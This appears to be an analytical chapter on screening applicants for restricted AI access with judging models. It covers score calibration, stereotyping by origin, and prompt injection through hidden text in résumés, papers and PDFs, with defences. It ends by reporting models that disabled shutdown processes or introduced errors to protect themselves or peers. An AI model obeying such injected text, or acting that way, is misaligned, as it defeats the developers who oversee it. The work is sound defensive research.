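A developer that has a collection of known misusers can avoid relying on the size of the scores by setting the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) applies a method of this kind, conformal risk control, to orders for synthetic DNA. The task was to decide from a protein's entry in a public database whether the protein was a toxin.

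Five language models read the entry and rated the hazard from 0 to 1. Hasan dropped the highest and lowest ratings, averaged the other three, and combined the result with two measures of how closely the protein resembled known toxins. To set the threshold, he used about 55 toxins that had played no part in building the score. He chose the highest threshold that satisfied

(toxins missed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

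where n is the number of toxins set aside and α is the highest miss rate he was willing to accept. With n = 55 and α = 5 per cent, the threshold may miss one toxin, because 2 ÷ 56 is 3.6 per cent, but not two, because 3 ÷ 56 is 5.4 per cent.

If the next toxin comes from the same population as those 55, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the possibility that the new toxin is among the hardest to catch. On average, the chance of missing it is at most α. This holds no matter how badly calibrated the language models are, and the developer doesn't need to know the base rate.

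With a bad score, the method can still keep the miss rate down, but only by flagging more harmless cases. When Hasan used only the similarity between protein sequences, he had to set the threshold so low that the system flagged every harmless protein. He tested the full system on ten biological families, each time leaving the family out when he built the score and set the threshold. It missed none of the 138 toxins and wrongly flagged one harmless protein.

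That result is impressive, but the database described what each protein does, and no comparable record exists of what Larch will do. The guarantee was also much weaker than the result. Toxins from a new family differ from those used to set the threshold, so Hasan had to add an allowance for the difference, which raised the ceiling on the miss rate from 5 per cent to between 24 and 49 per cent, depending on the family.

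The number of known cases also limits how low a miss rate the formula can guarantee. With n known cases, the lowest is 1 ÷ (n + 1), even if the threshold misses none of them. For 55 toxins, that is about 1.8 per cent. A developer would need at least 19 known misusers to guarantee a miss rate of 5 per cent, and 999 to guarantee 0.1 per cent. This 0.1 per cent is the share of misusers who get through, so it is much stricter than a refusal threshold of 0.1 per cent. If only 10 of 10,000 applicants would misuse access, a miss rate of 5 per cent would let through one misuser for every 20,000 applicants.

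### Applicants who adapt

Both the corrected scores and the guaranteed miss rate assume that future applicants resemble past ones. The guarantee requires that if the next misuser were shuffled in among the known ones, no one could tell which was new. Toxins within the same family nearly meet this condition because they don't change to evade screening, as a misuser might.

People who want access, however, can rewrite their applications after a refusal. If each version had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, ten attempts would succeed about 40 per cent of the time. An applicant who learned from each refusal would succeed more often. The next person who plans to misuse a system may also have studied how earlier misusers got caught.

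Hasan excludes deliberate evasion from his guarantee and points out that an attacker could target the language models through the wording of an order. His allowance for new families doesn't solve this, because he calculated it from the scores of toxins he already had. A developer can't measure in advance how far applicants will change their files.

The scores are still somewhat useful when applicants adapt to them. The developer can limit resubmissions, keep the threshold secret and check regularly whether newly discovered misusers had lower scores than earlier ones. It can also give more weight to evidence that an applicant can't easily rewrite, such as the bank's own confirmation that Larch tested its systems.

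## Stereotyping of organizations

Larch Security is small, new and Georgian, and few people have heard of it. Any of these facts could raise its risk score without helping the developer predict what Larch will do.

### What counts as stereotyping

A judging model stereotypes an organization when it judges it by a group it belongs to, and that group says nothing sound about the request. In principle, a developer could check whether a group matters by comparing two probabilities:

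P(misuse | rest of the file) and P(misuse | rest of the file, group)

If the probabilities are equal, the group adds no information, so it shouldn't change the score. They can be equal even when the group has a worse record. Suppose new firms misuse access more often than old ones, but only because more of them lack a client who will confirm their work. Once the bank has confirmed that Larch tested its systems, Larch's age no longer matters. If the probabilities differ, the group is informative, but the model still needs evidence of how informative it is.

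An organization's own record of misuse is evidence about that organization. If Larch had once attacked a company without permission, its risk score should rise wherever it is based. Applying a legal rule that names a country or an organization, such as the June 2026 directive on foreign nationals, doesn't require prediction. A judging model should check whether such a rule applies without changing the risk score, because otherwise applicants the rule allows may get higher scores for resembling those it bars. Sparse public records make an estimate less certain, but they don't by themselves make misuse more likely.

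Some applicants are harder to classify.

| Applicant | Sound reason for caution | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| University on one country's sanctions list | The developer must obey that country's law, or the reason for the listing involves this laboratory | Every department there does weapons research |
| Defence contractor | It has broken export rules, or mainly serves customers the developer's policy restricts | Military work makes a firm reckless |
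| Unknown start-up | Its claims contradict official records | A firm nobody has heard of is hiding something |
| Activist group that tests surveillance software | It plans to test systems without permission | Other activists have broken into systems, so this group will |

The university is the most difficult case, because a listing can be legally binding for one developer and only evidence for another. A developer that is not legally bound by the listing should still find out why the university is listed. If the reason is missile research, the listing matters a good deal for a request from the aerospace department but very little for one from the dental school.

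Stereotypes can also favour an applicant. A model may approve a request from a famous defence contractor because of the contractor's name, when it would have questioned the same request from anyone else.

### How a model acquires these associations

Language models learn from text that covers some organizations far more than others, and recognizing a name can strongly affect their choices. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), three models chose between ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands. They recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. Shoppers may have good reasons to prefer a brand they know, and choosing skincare is very different from granting access to an AI model. But Larch, too, will be an unfamiliar name beside firms that appear in thousands of articles about security.

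Thin coverage can also make a model more positive. In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) found that ChatGPT was more optimistic about Chinese companies than the Chinese model DeepSeek was, and made less accurate financial forecasts for them. The difference followed gaps in news coverage between the two countries, and it disappeared when the researchers supplied Chinese news. A judging model that has read little about Georgian firms might therefore miss a scandal that only the Georgian press reported.

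Prestige can lead a model to make false assumptions. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 nano write 8,000 CVs for invented academics at four American universities. The model gave tenure much more often to those at Harvard and Stanford than to those at two little-known universities nearby. In reality, tenure is more common at institutions that do less research.

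The language of a name matters too. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, a test of AI agents for mortgage lending, added payments from invented companies to bank statements and asked seven models which deposits could have come from abroad. On average, the models picked out about 19 per cent of companies with English names and 83 per cent of those with names in other languages. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a Chinese name is weak evidence that a payment came from China. But writing the same Hindi names in Latin letters cut the rate from 90 to 30 per cent. Larch's name could have a similar effect if its documents are in Georgian script.

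News about crime is another likely source of stereotypes. Toles and colleagues also tested informal money-transfer networks such as hawala. These networks have some association with criminals and terrorists, but many poor migrant workers use them to send money home. On questions unrelated to foreign payments, Gemini 3.1 Pro included these transfers 23 percentage points more often than payments through foreign companies such as Alipay. The study didn't trace this difference to news reports. Claude Sonnet 4.6 included the transfers 7 percentage points less often, so the association doesn't affect every model in the same way.

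### What the experiments found

No published experiment seems to have measured stereotyping in requests for restricted AI models. The most similar task is in *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026), where five models played a professor whom other researchers had asked for a paywalled article, a private dataset or a CV. In a pilot, every model approved every request, whatever the requester's country. The team then made the models choose between a requester from the richer "Global North" and one from the "Global South", and collected about 304,000 decisions.

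| Model | How often it chose the Global South requester |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% |

The three large models strongly favoured people from poor countries, and had little or no preference for the Global South when the two countries had equal incomes. The two small models favoured the Global North regardless of income. Georgia was an exception for Gemma, which chose it in 53 per cent of comparisons and classified it as part of the Global North. This may be because Georgia is also the name of a US state.

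Sharing an article with a stranger is nearly harmless, so a model's generosity towards poorer countries may not extend to writing exploits. The pilot also shows that a model can have a strong preference that has no effect on easy requests and appears only when it has to choose, so a developer should test for bias on borderline applications.

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, separated the effects of a university's prestige and its country by comparing prestigious and obscure universities in the US and Latin America. Four fairly small models scored applicants from 0 to 10 for jobs, scholarships, grants and business loans. On average, a prestigious university added 0.19 points and an American one added 0.13. For loans, the task closest to judging risk, prestige added 0.28 and an American university added 0.26. The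 ethnic origin of the applicant's name had no significant effect, so a developer that tested only people's names would have missed the bias.

Even differences of a quarter of a point can matter near a threshold. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 computer-science papers while changing details about the author. Among papers that a conference had rejected, one model, QwQ 32B, accepted 21.4 per cent when the author was presented as coming from a highly ranked university and 17.5 per cent when the university was lower-ranked.

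Some of the bias didn't show in the final ratings. For papers the conference had accepted, Ministral 8B gave both kinds of university the same whole-number rating in 94 per cent of comparisons. But when the team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, the highly ranked university scored higher in 69 per cent of comparisons and lower in 27 per cent. Many of these differences may have been tiny, but even tiny differences could lead to refusals if a developer refuses applicants with a risk score above 0.1 per cent. This bias would matter even more if institutions vouched for applicants, because the developer would have to choose which institutions to trust.

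Results vary widely between models and subjects. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) gave 11 models pairs of cases that differed only in a detail they considered irrelevant. Changing a mark of prestige reversed 5.8 per cent of decisions overall, but trivial changes in wording reversed about 5 per cent, so the average effect of prestige was barely above noise. In finance, changing the mark of prestige reversed 22.6 per cent of decisions. Not every detail was irrelevant, however, since one pair replaced a leading JP Morgan analyst with an amateur's blog. Claude Opus 4.6 changed its decision in 2 per cent of the prestige pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 10 per cent, so a developer can't assume that models from one company behave alike.

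The evidence on nationality is mixed. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, even one from DeepSeek, agreed less with a text when told that a person from China had written it. In simulated immigration decisions, however, *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) found no significant effect for most countries, although it used older models. In the study of DNA orders, the models made more mistakes about customers in China, but the extra mistakes were failures to raise a flag, which would have helped those customers.

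A model might also treat an organization differently because of where the model was developed. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organization than for a Chinese one. Code for a US defence contractor was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable. This was a coding task, but a developer using someone else's model to judge access requests should check for a similar bias.

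Bias toward the model's own maker seems less of a problem. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company they were told had made them, even a fictitious one. But *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested models acting as judges and found no significant preference for their own makers at any of seven companies.

### A paired test on Larch

A developer can look for stereotyping with a paired test, submitting the same application twice and changing only the firm's identity. Suppose the developer writes 400 applications, many of them borderline, from small testing firms. It submits each one once as Larch Security of Tbilisi and once as Fenwick Security of Leeds.

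| Verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Refused only as Larch | 40 |
| Refused only as Fenwick | 15 |
| Same verdict both times | 345 |

The gap in refusal rates is

(40 − 15) ÷ 400 = 6.25 percentage points.

To see whether this could be chance, look only at the 55 pairs with different verdicts. If the identity made no difference, each would be equally likely to go against Larch or Fenwick, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15, in either direction, is about 0.001. McNemar's test, a standard approximation, gives

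(40 − 15)² ÷ (40 + 15) ≈ 11.4,

which is well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2.7 to 9.8 points. The identity therefore almost certainly affects the verdicts, but the developer can't be sure by how much. If 6.25 points is right, 1,000 firms like Larch would receive about 60 more refusals under the Georgian identity.

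The developer should also submit each application twice unchanged, to see how often the verdict changes at random. If the 55 pairs with different verdicts had split 28 to 27, the gap would have been close to zero. That would suggest the judge was unreliable rather than biased against Larch.

A few details could spoil the test. If the model can search the web, it will find different pages for the two firms, so the developer should give it the same saved results, edited to match each name. The two cities are also in countries with different laws, which the developer's policy may take into account, so for this test the policy must either treat the two countries alike or leave the legal environment out. Changing the name and city together can't show which of them matters, so the developer needs further pairs that change only one. And if the developer tries 20 changes that have no effect, about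 one will look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance.

### Remedies and their costs

Hiding the name and city would close the gap in this test, because the two files would become identical, but it could also make the judgements worse. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, had GPT-4o mini read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and estimate the probability of a credit downgrade within a year. Its predictions were less accurate when the researchers masked names, numbers and places. Restoring the numbers, or the names of companies and executives, recovered more of the lost accuracy than restoring the places. If the same is true of access requests, hiding Larch's city would reduce accuracy less than hiding its name.

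Hiding names also works better for some organizations than for others. GPT-4o mini could tell who had really written six of the ten papers that Howell and colleagues used, until the team reworded the titles and abstracts. A model is unlikely to recognize Larch from an anonymous file, but it might recognize a famous competitor, which would then keep the advantage of its reputation. The developer would also have to hide the names of Larch's testers, because *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) found that replacing a stated nationality with a typical name from that country reduced stereotyped errors but didn't eliminate them.

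The developer can't verify an applicant without its name, so it would have to split the work between two models. One could check the file under Larch's real name and report that the firm has two certified testers, a confirmed bank reference and no known misuse. The other could estimate the risk from that report alone, which would leave out the name. The report must include any past misuse, because otherwise hiding the name would protect the applicants the developer most needs to catch.

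Fixed criteria limit how much an impression can affect the verdict. Basu and Chakraborty had models extract facts from each case and had an ordinary program apply a set formula to decide. This reduced the share of reversed decisions for seven of nine models, and the median reduction was 49 per cent. For GPT-5.2 the share rose from 3.7 to 6.2 per cent, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. A formula also can't deal with an unusual but legitimate applicant, and its result still depends on a model's judgement if one of the "facts" is whether the firm seems reputable.

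Scoring each piece of evidence separately has had mixed results. Toles and colleagues asked models to state the assumptions behind each answer, rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and keep only the answers rated 5, which were meant to need no assumptions. For company names, this cut the average gap between English and other languages from 65 to 49 points. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 78 points to 2, but Kimi K2.6's rose from 64 to 84. A developer judging Larch could similarly ask which assumptions each concern depends on. For example, "Georgian firms are risky" requires far more assumptions than "the bank says it never hired Larch".

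The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be fair, and this once looked very promising. Anthropic's *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) found that Claude 2.0 discriminated both for and against certain groups, and that careful instructions greatly reduced this. But *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that such instructions failed in more realistic hiring tests. When the prompt included details such as the employer's name and culture, or said to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with differences in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. Some models inferred race from membership of a college's alumni group. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias, so a reviewer may not detect bias by reading a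 judging model's explanation of why it refused Larch.

Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal representations of race and gender, which usually brought the difference below 1 percentage point. This requires access to the model's internals, and a developer would also have to find and test equivalent representations for countries or prestige. Removing those could also remove useful information.

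When the problem is a lack of information, it is better to supply that information, as Cao and colleagues did with Chinese news. For Larch, that means searching Georgian-language sources before judging how well known the firm is. Searching takes more work than hiding the firm's name, but it can also uncover real reasons for concern.

### Does origin carry real information?

There is a reasonable case for considering an applicant's origin. Some governments can force a local firm to hand over its tools, and some rarely prosecute people who attack foreign companies. If misuse really is more common among applicants from one country, a judging model that ignores this will make avoidable mistakes. Howell and colleagues accept that an affiliation can be informative about an institution's resources and track record. It couldn't be in their experiment, because the papers were identical, but applicants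 for access differ in ways their files don't show.

Neither the developer nor the judging model has accurate rates of misuse for each country. Suppose 0.1 per cent of applicants from one country would misuse access and 0.2 per cent from another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer would have to follow about 23,500 approved applicants from each country and detect every case of misuse. If it watched one country's users more closely, it would find more misuse among them even if the rates were equal. If it refused most applicants from that country, it would have too few users from there to discover that its judgment was wrong.

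The model's own impressions are a poor substitute for this data. GPT-4.1 nano reversed the relation between prestige and tenure, even though published statistics on tenure exist. In the study by AlDahoul and colleagues, the large and small models favored opposite groups. Those choices weren't estimates of risk, but they give little reason to trust a model's impression of a country. Attackers can also register a company in a country the model rates as low-risk, while an honest firm in Tbilisi has no good reason to move.

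These objections are much weaker against a written rule. A developer with evidence that a government compels firms to hand over their tools can require extra safeguards from every firm under that government, publish the requirement and let applicants contest it. The judging model would then only have to check where Larch is registered and whether it meets the requirement. Georgia wouldn't affect Larch's risk score.

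## Hidden instructions and false statements in applications

A judging model can stereotype Larch even when no one is trying to mislead it. Applicants can also cause errors on purpose, because they write much of what the model reads. They can lie, or word true facts to earn a better score. They can also use prompt injection, which means including text that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from the developer.

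| What the applicant does | Why the verdict improves | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model an instruction | The model follows the applicant's rules instead of the developer's | Finding text that addresses the model |
| States something false | The model applies the right rules to a wrong fact | An independent record |
| Polishes the wording | The model gives the same facts more weight | A plainly worded version of the same file |

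Prompt injection can do the most damage. A false statement helps an applicant only if the model accepts it and nothing else in the file rules the applicant out, but a model that follows an injected instruction might approve an applicant despite accurate information in the file that should rule them out.

Hidden instructions and false statements can overlap. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, researchers planted three kinds of text in résumés: orders to make a favourable decision, claims that the employer had waived the requirements, and instructions to accept weaker evidence. The claimed waiver is both a false statement and an instruction. The text about evidence doesn't mention the outcome, so a person skimming the file might take it for a routine note.

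### Why a model can't separate instructions from evidence

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published guidance by David C, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares the problem with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

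A language model has no equivalent, because the developer's policy and Larch's file reach it as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from all of them. Labels marking where the file begins and ends are part of the same sequence. Developers can make prompt injection harder, but David C warns that they may never be able to rule it out, and that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

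Judging is also harder to protect than many other tasks. A model translating Larch's file doesn't need to act on anything in it, but a model judging the file has to let Larch's statements affect its verdict. It should count a client's written permission as evidence and ignore a claim that the developer has already waived the check. The model can distinguish the two only by their meaning, and it has to do so correctly every time.

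The applicant's text can reach the model by several routes. In DNA screening, Acelas and colleagues warn about free-text fields, submitted documents and web pages that the model retrieves. Larch's file has all three: a description of the planned work, the redacted bank report and the firm's website. Larch also writes its testers' biographies for conference pages and chose the company name that appears in the Georgian register. A PDF can contain text that software extracts but people can't see, because it is tiny, matches the background or lies outside the page.

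Outsiders can use some of these routes too. A competitor could publish a page about Larch containing text meant to get Larch's application refused, so a hidden instruction in the search results doesn't prove that the applicant put it there.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The closest real case comes from scientific publishing, where some reviewers use language models to assess papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 research papers containing instructions to such models. Ten included a request for a positive review, three a request to recommend acceptance, two both requests, and three a detailed outline of the desired review. According to the research survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the writers often hid these instructions in white or microscopic type.

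In controlled experiments, hidden instructions led AI reviewers to give higher ratings and report fewer weaknesses. Some models were highly vulnerable, while others were much more resistant. Wang and colleagues found only limited evidence that such manipulation has changed a conference's decisions.

Some researchers have used the same weakness to catch reviewers who use a model to write their reviews. They hid instructions in papers telling the model to add a particular citation, and on average 98.6 per cent of the AI-written reviews in their tests contained it. Models may be more likely to follow this instruction than one demanding a better score, because adding a citation is harmless, but the result shows that they can reliably follow instructions hidden in the text they are reviewing.

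Conferences responded in different ways. AISTATS 2026 lets authors use AI but bans reviewers from using language models, and it treats hidden requests for a favourable review as misconduct. ICLR combines automated screening with checks by several people and a right of appeal, and EMNLP sends suspicious papers to senior staff. ICML 2026 put hidden markers in papers to identify reviewers who used language models after agreeing not to, and checked the results by hand before imposing sanctions. AAAI-26 provided an AI review for all 22,977 papers in full review, but these reviews did not include a score or a recommendation to accept.

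Nobody has shown how well these rules work. They probably deter scientists, who have careers to lose, more than they would deter applicants for AI access. An applicant who plans to sell exploits, for example, is already risking much worse than a misconduct finding.

### Hidden text in job applications

Job applications provide much more data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden text in about 1 per cent. In the dataset covering the longest period, the rate was 0.6 to 0.8 per cent until 2023, rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent by late 2025.

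The true rate could be higher. Zhang and colleagues found no hidden text in a sample of 100 résumés that both of their detectors had passed. But that result is compatible with hidden text in up to about 3 per cent of the passed résumés, which would be more than the detectors found.

More than 90 per cent of the hidden passages listed skills, experience or phrases from the job advertisement and contained no instruction. Applicants were already hiding such text in 2019, probably to fool software that counted keywords. Zhang and colleagues call it data injection, but for a judging model it works more like a lie or a boast that human readers can't see.

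Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how adding one sentence to one candidate's résumé changed that candidate's rank. Two models ranked ten invented candidates for an IT support job. The sentence either praised the candidate without adding any facts or told the model to rank the candidate above everyone else. The table shows how many places the candidate gained on average.

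| Candidate | Added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As experienced as all the others | Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| As experienced as all the others | Instruction | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Less experienced than half the others | Praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Less experienced than half the others | Instruction | 6.5 | 2.6 |

A single sentence could count for more with DeepSeek than five years of experience. Newer models may be less susceptible to this, but real applicants could write something more effective than one stock sentence.

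The advantage shrank as more candidates used the same trick, and nearly disappeared once about 80 per cent of them did. An access programme wouldn't have this protection, because job candidates compete for the top places, while a developer could approve every applicant who fooled the model.

### Polished writing

An applicant can also improve its chances without hiding anything. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reworded the abstracts of research papers without changing the science or knowing which model would review them. The rewording succeeded more than half the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection.

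Wang and colleagues describe two experiments that reworded papers while keeping the scientific content fixed. One used the AI reviewer's feedback to revise each paper repeatedly and raised scores by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, while the other raised them by 0.45 points. In a further study, researchers damaged the links between a paper's evidence and its conclusions, and the effect on the AI reviewers' scores was not statistically larger than that of cosmetic edits.

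These results come from papers, which are much longer and more technical than access requests. But the effect could easily apply to Larch's description of its planned work, which a developer can't check against any record. Good writing used to be weak evidence that an applicant understood the work, but anyone can now get it from a language model in minutes, so a developer should give it almost no weight.

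Penalizing applications for sounding AI-written would be a mistake, however. Larch's staff work in Georgian and might sensibly use a model to write in English. AI-text detectors are also unreliable, and Wang and colleagues point to evidence that they can wrongly flag people who aren't native English speakers. When organizers of the NeurIPS 2026 conference checked 969 papers, a detector gave 28.2 per cent the maximum AI score, but the share rated AI-written with high confidence fell to 12.7 per cent when they analysed the papers in 100-word pieces.

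A better approach is to reduce the effect of wording on the risk score. The developer can ask applicants for short factual answers, then test the model with the same facts written once in plain English and once in polished prose. If the score changes, it depends partly on style.

### How often current models resist

The newest models resist hidden instructions much better than those of a year ago. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks placed in material it read while working, such as web pages or uploaded files. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23 per cent.

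OpenAI ran this test with GPT-Red, a model it built to generate attacks, and it also uses GPT-Red's approach in training. The score therefore partly reflects training on similar attacks. However, Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more attacks left AI agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

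An outside test by the security company Gray Swan was less reassuring. It used 1,810 attacks on coding, computer use and other tools. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one would succeed was 8.5 per cent for Astra and 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model to date on an external test of hidden instructions, but that it accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. A judging model with that weakness might ignore a hidden command and still accept an applicant's false claim that a client has agreed to an attack.

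None of these rates comes from tests in which a model judged applications. Gray Swan tested whether hidden text could make a model steal data, destroy files or move money, all of which are clearly outside its task. A hijacked judging model would only have to write "approve", which is a normal part of its job. Models could therefore be easier to hijack when they judge access requests, and no published test seems to have measured this.

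### What happens when applicants try again

If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which allows about 52 applications a year. The table shows the possible effect, using OpenAI's figures.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 52 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
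| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 32% | 86% |

At a resistance rate of 99.79 per cent, one persistent applicant would still have about a one in ten chance of getting through within a year.

Real attempts aren't independent, though. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards, and that 78.6 per cent of attackers' efforts had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level by the eighth. Some situations must therefore be much harder to attack than others, and repeating an attack in the harder ones achieves little. With safeguards, 57.1 per cent of efforts had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

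Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to trick an assistant running on Opus 4.6 all failed. He still advises against using such a system where one successful attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Granting access to a misuser can cause such damage, since revoking the access later doesn't undo the sale of an exploit.

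### Defences and what they leave open

The developer's simplest defence is to put the applicant's text inside labelled fields and tell the model that nothing in those fields is an instruction. David C cites Microsoft research showing that this makes attacks harder, but the model still reads the text, so an attack can still work. Fields that accept only a number or a date are safer because an applicant can't write a sentence in them. Larch can give its registration number in such a field, but it needs free text to describe its plans for the model.

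A developer might have one model read Larch's application and a second model decide on it, so that the second doesn't see Larch's name. This can also keep Larch's own words from the second model. But it blocks hidden instructions only if the first model passes on just a fixed list of numbers, dates and menu choices. If the first model writes a summary instead, it may include the instructions.

Even with a strict list, hidden text could make the first model enter a false value. The list also loses details that matter for a severity rating, such as exactly which systems Larch plans to attack.

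Acelas and colleagues recommend testing each verdict against facts that tools have verified, instead of trusting the model's written answer. This deals with false values. For example, ordinary software could check Larch's certificates against the issuer's database and count only those the database confirms. No text in Larch's file can change that database. The software could still match the wrong record, as most of the models did with PathoSense, and no database covers what Larch will do next.

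Detection followed by human review works best on text that people can't see. Zhang and colleagues built a detector that looks for tiny or background-coloured text and has a language model check whatever it finds. Running it cost about a hundredth of a cent per résumé, and about 86 per cent of its alarms were correct.

General-purpose detectors did much worse in a test on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector found only five of the 100, and another found only seven. A third found 87 but flagged more than 9,000 résumés, so a human would have had to review almost all of them. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much either, because an attacker can always find new ones.

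If an attacker leaves the instructions visible, a human reviewer might read them. *ResumeShield* (2026), which tests layered defences on invented résumés, identifies a similar dilemma about whether to hide text. The reviewer needs to see the original page, because a hijacked model might leave the suspicious text out of its summary.

An honest application from Larch could easily look suspicious. If Larch redacted the bank report by drawing black boxes over the text, software may still extract the words underneath, which would look like hidden text. If Larch tested the bank's chatbot, the report might quote the attacks it used. The reviewer should ask why the text is there before treating it as evidence of dishonesty.

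The developer can also limit the damage by giving the judging model few powers. David C recommends that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The model reading Larch's file shouldn't be able to open other applicants' files, send emails or switch on access. Larch could still get a falsely favourable report, but a single file couldn't compromise the whole programme.

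Limiting an applicant to three applications a year instead of 52 cuts the chance of at least one success against a model with Astra's rate from about 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent. But an attacker could apply through several companies, or practise on publicly available models first. Wang and colleagues note that attacks refined on one AI reviewer can transfer to others, so keeping the judging model's identity secret helps only partly.

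The developer should also be careful about what it tells rejected applicants. If it gave Larch a risk score after each refusal, an attacker in Larch's position could see whether the latest change to the application had lowered the score. Naming a missing document instead would help an honest firm just as much and reveal far less to an attacker.

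## Whether the judging model should be less capable than the governed model

An attack that fails on one model may work on another, so a developer has to choose carefully which model reads Larch's file. The developer restricts the governed model because of what it can do, which seems a good reason to use a less capable model as the judge. However, a model that is weaker than the governed model in some respects can be stronger in others.

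### Four kinds of ability

Broad tests of reasoning and knowledge measure general ability. Knowledge of the dangerous field is narrower. For Larch's request, it means knowing how exploits work and what a good one would let someone do. Skill at persuasion is the ability to change someone's mind, while resistance to manipulation means keeping a sound judgement when someone tries to change it.

More capable models don't always resist manipulation better. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development, but was only about as resistant to malicious attacks when working as an agent. Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, had mixed results on hidden instructions and unverifiable claims of authorization. After a public competition to attack 13 models, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) concluded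 that resistance depended more on a model's family and training than on its raw capability. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), a test of mostly small models, the best persuaders were among the easiest to persuade.

General ability seems to make a judge more consistent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) asked eight models to choose the better of two answers, then swapped their order. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict 32 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 15 per cent for the MiniMax models. In *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), more capable judges also agreed more with human reviewers about which research papers were borderline, though that comparison used only 20 papers.

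Sometimes the governed model is no more capable than the public one. Anthropic explains in its system card that Mythos 5.1 and the generally available Fable 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and differ only in their safeguards. If Fable 5.1 judged Larch's application for access to Mythos 5.1, the judge would be the same model as the governed one, with more of its cyber work blocked.

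Those blocks could also unintentionally change which model does the judging. When Fable 5 launched, a request in Anthropic's apps that triggered its cyber safeguards went to Opus 4.8 instead. A file full of exploit reports might trigger those safeguards, so a developer should record which model produced each verdict.

### The case for a weaker judge

A developer can't rely on a new model's answers about its own safety when deciding whether to release it, because nobody yet knows whether those answers deserve trust. The essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that Anthropic, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing Opus 4.6, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own measurements this way. If Larch applied for access to a new model on launch day, a judge running on that model would have the same problem.

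But this argument supports using a judge that the developer has already cleared, not necessarily one weaker than the governed model. A small model finished last week is weaker than Mythos but no better tested. After a year in use, the governed model may also have passed every check that the judge has.

The second premise is that a weaker model is less likely to pursue aims of its own. Recent evidence doesn't support this as a general rule. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including the fairly small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all of them sometimes misbehaved to protect themselves or another model, for example by introducing errors into their work or disabling a shutdown process.

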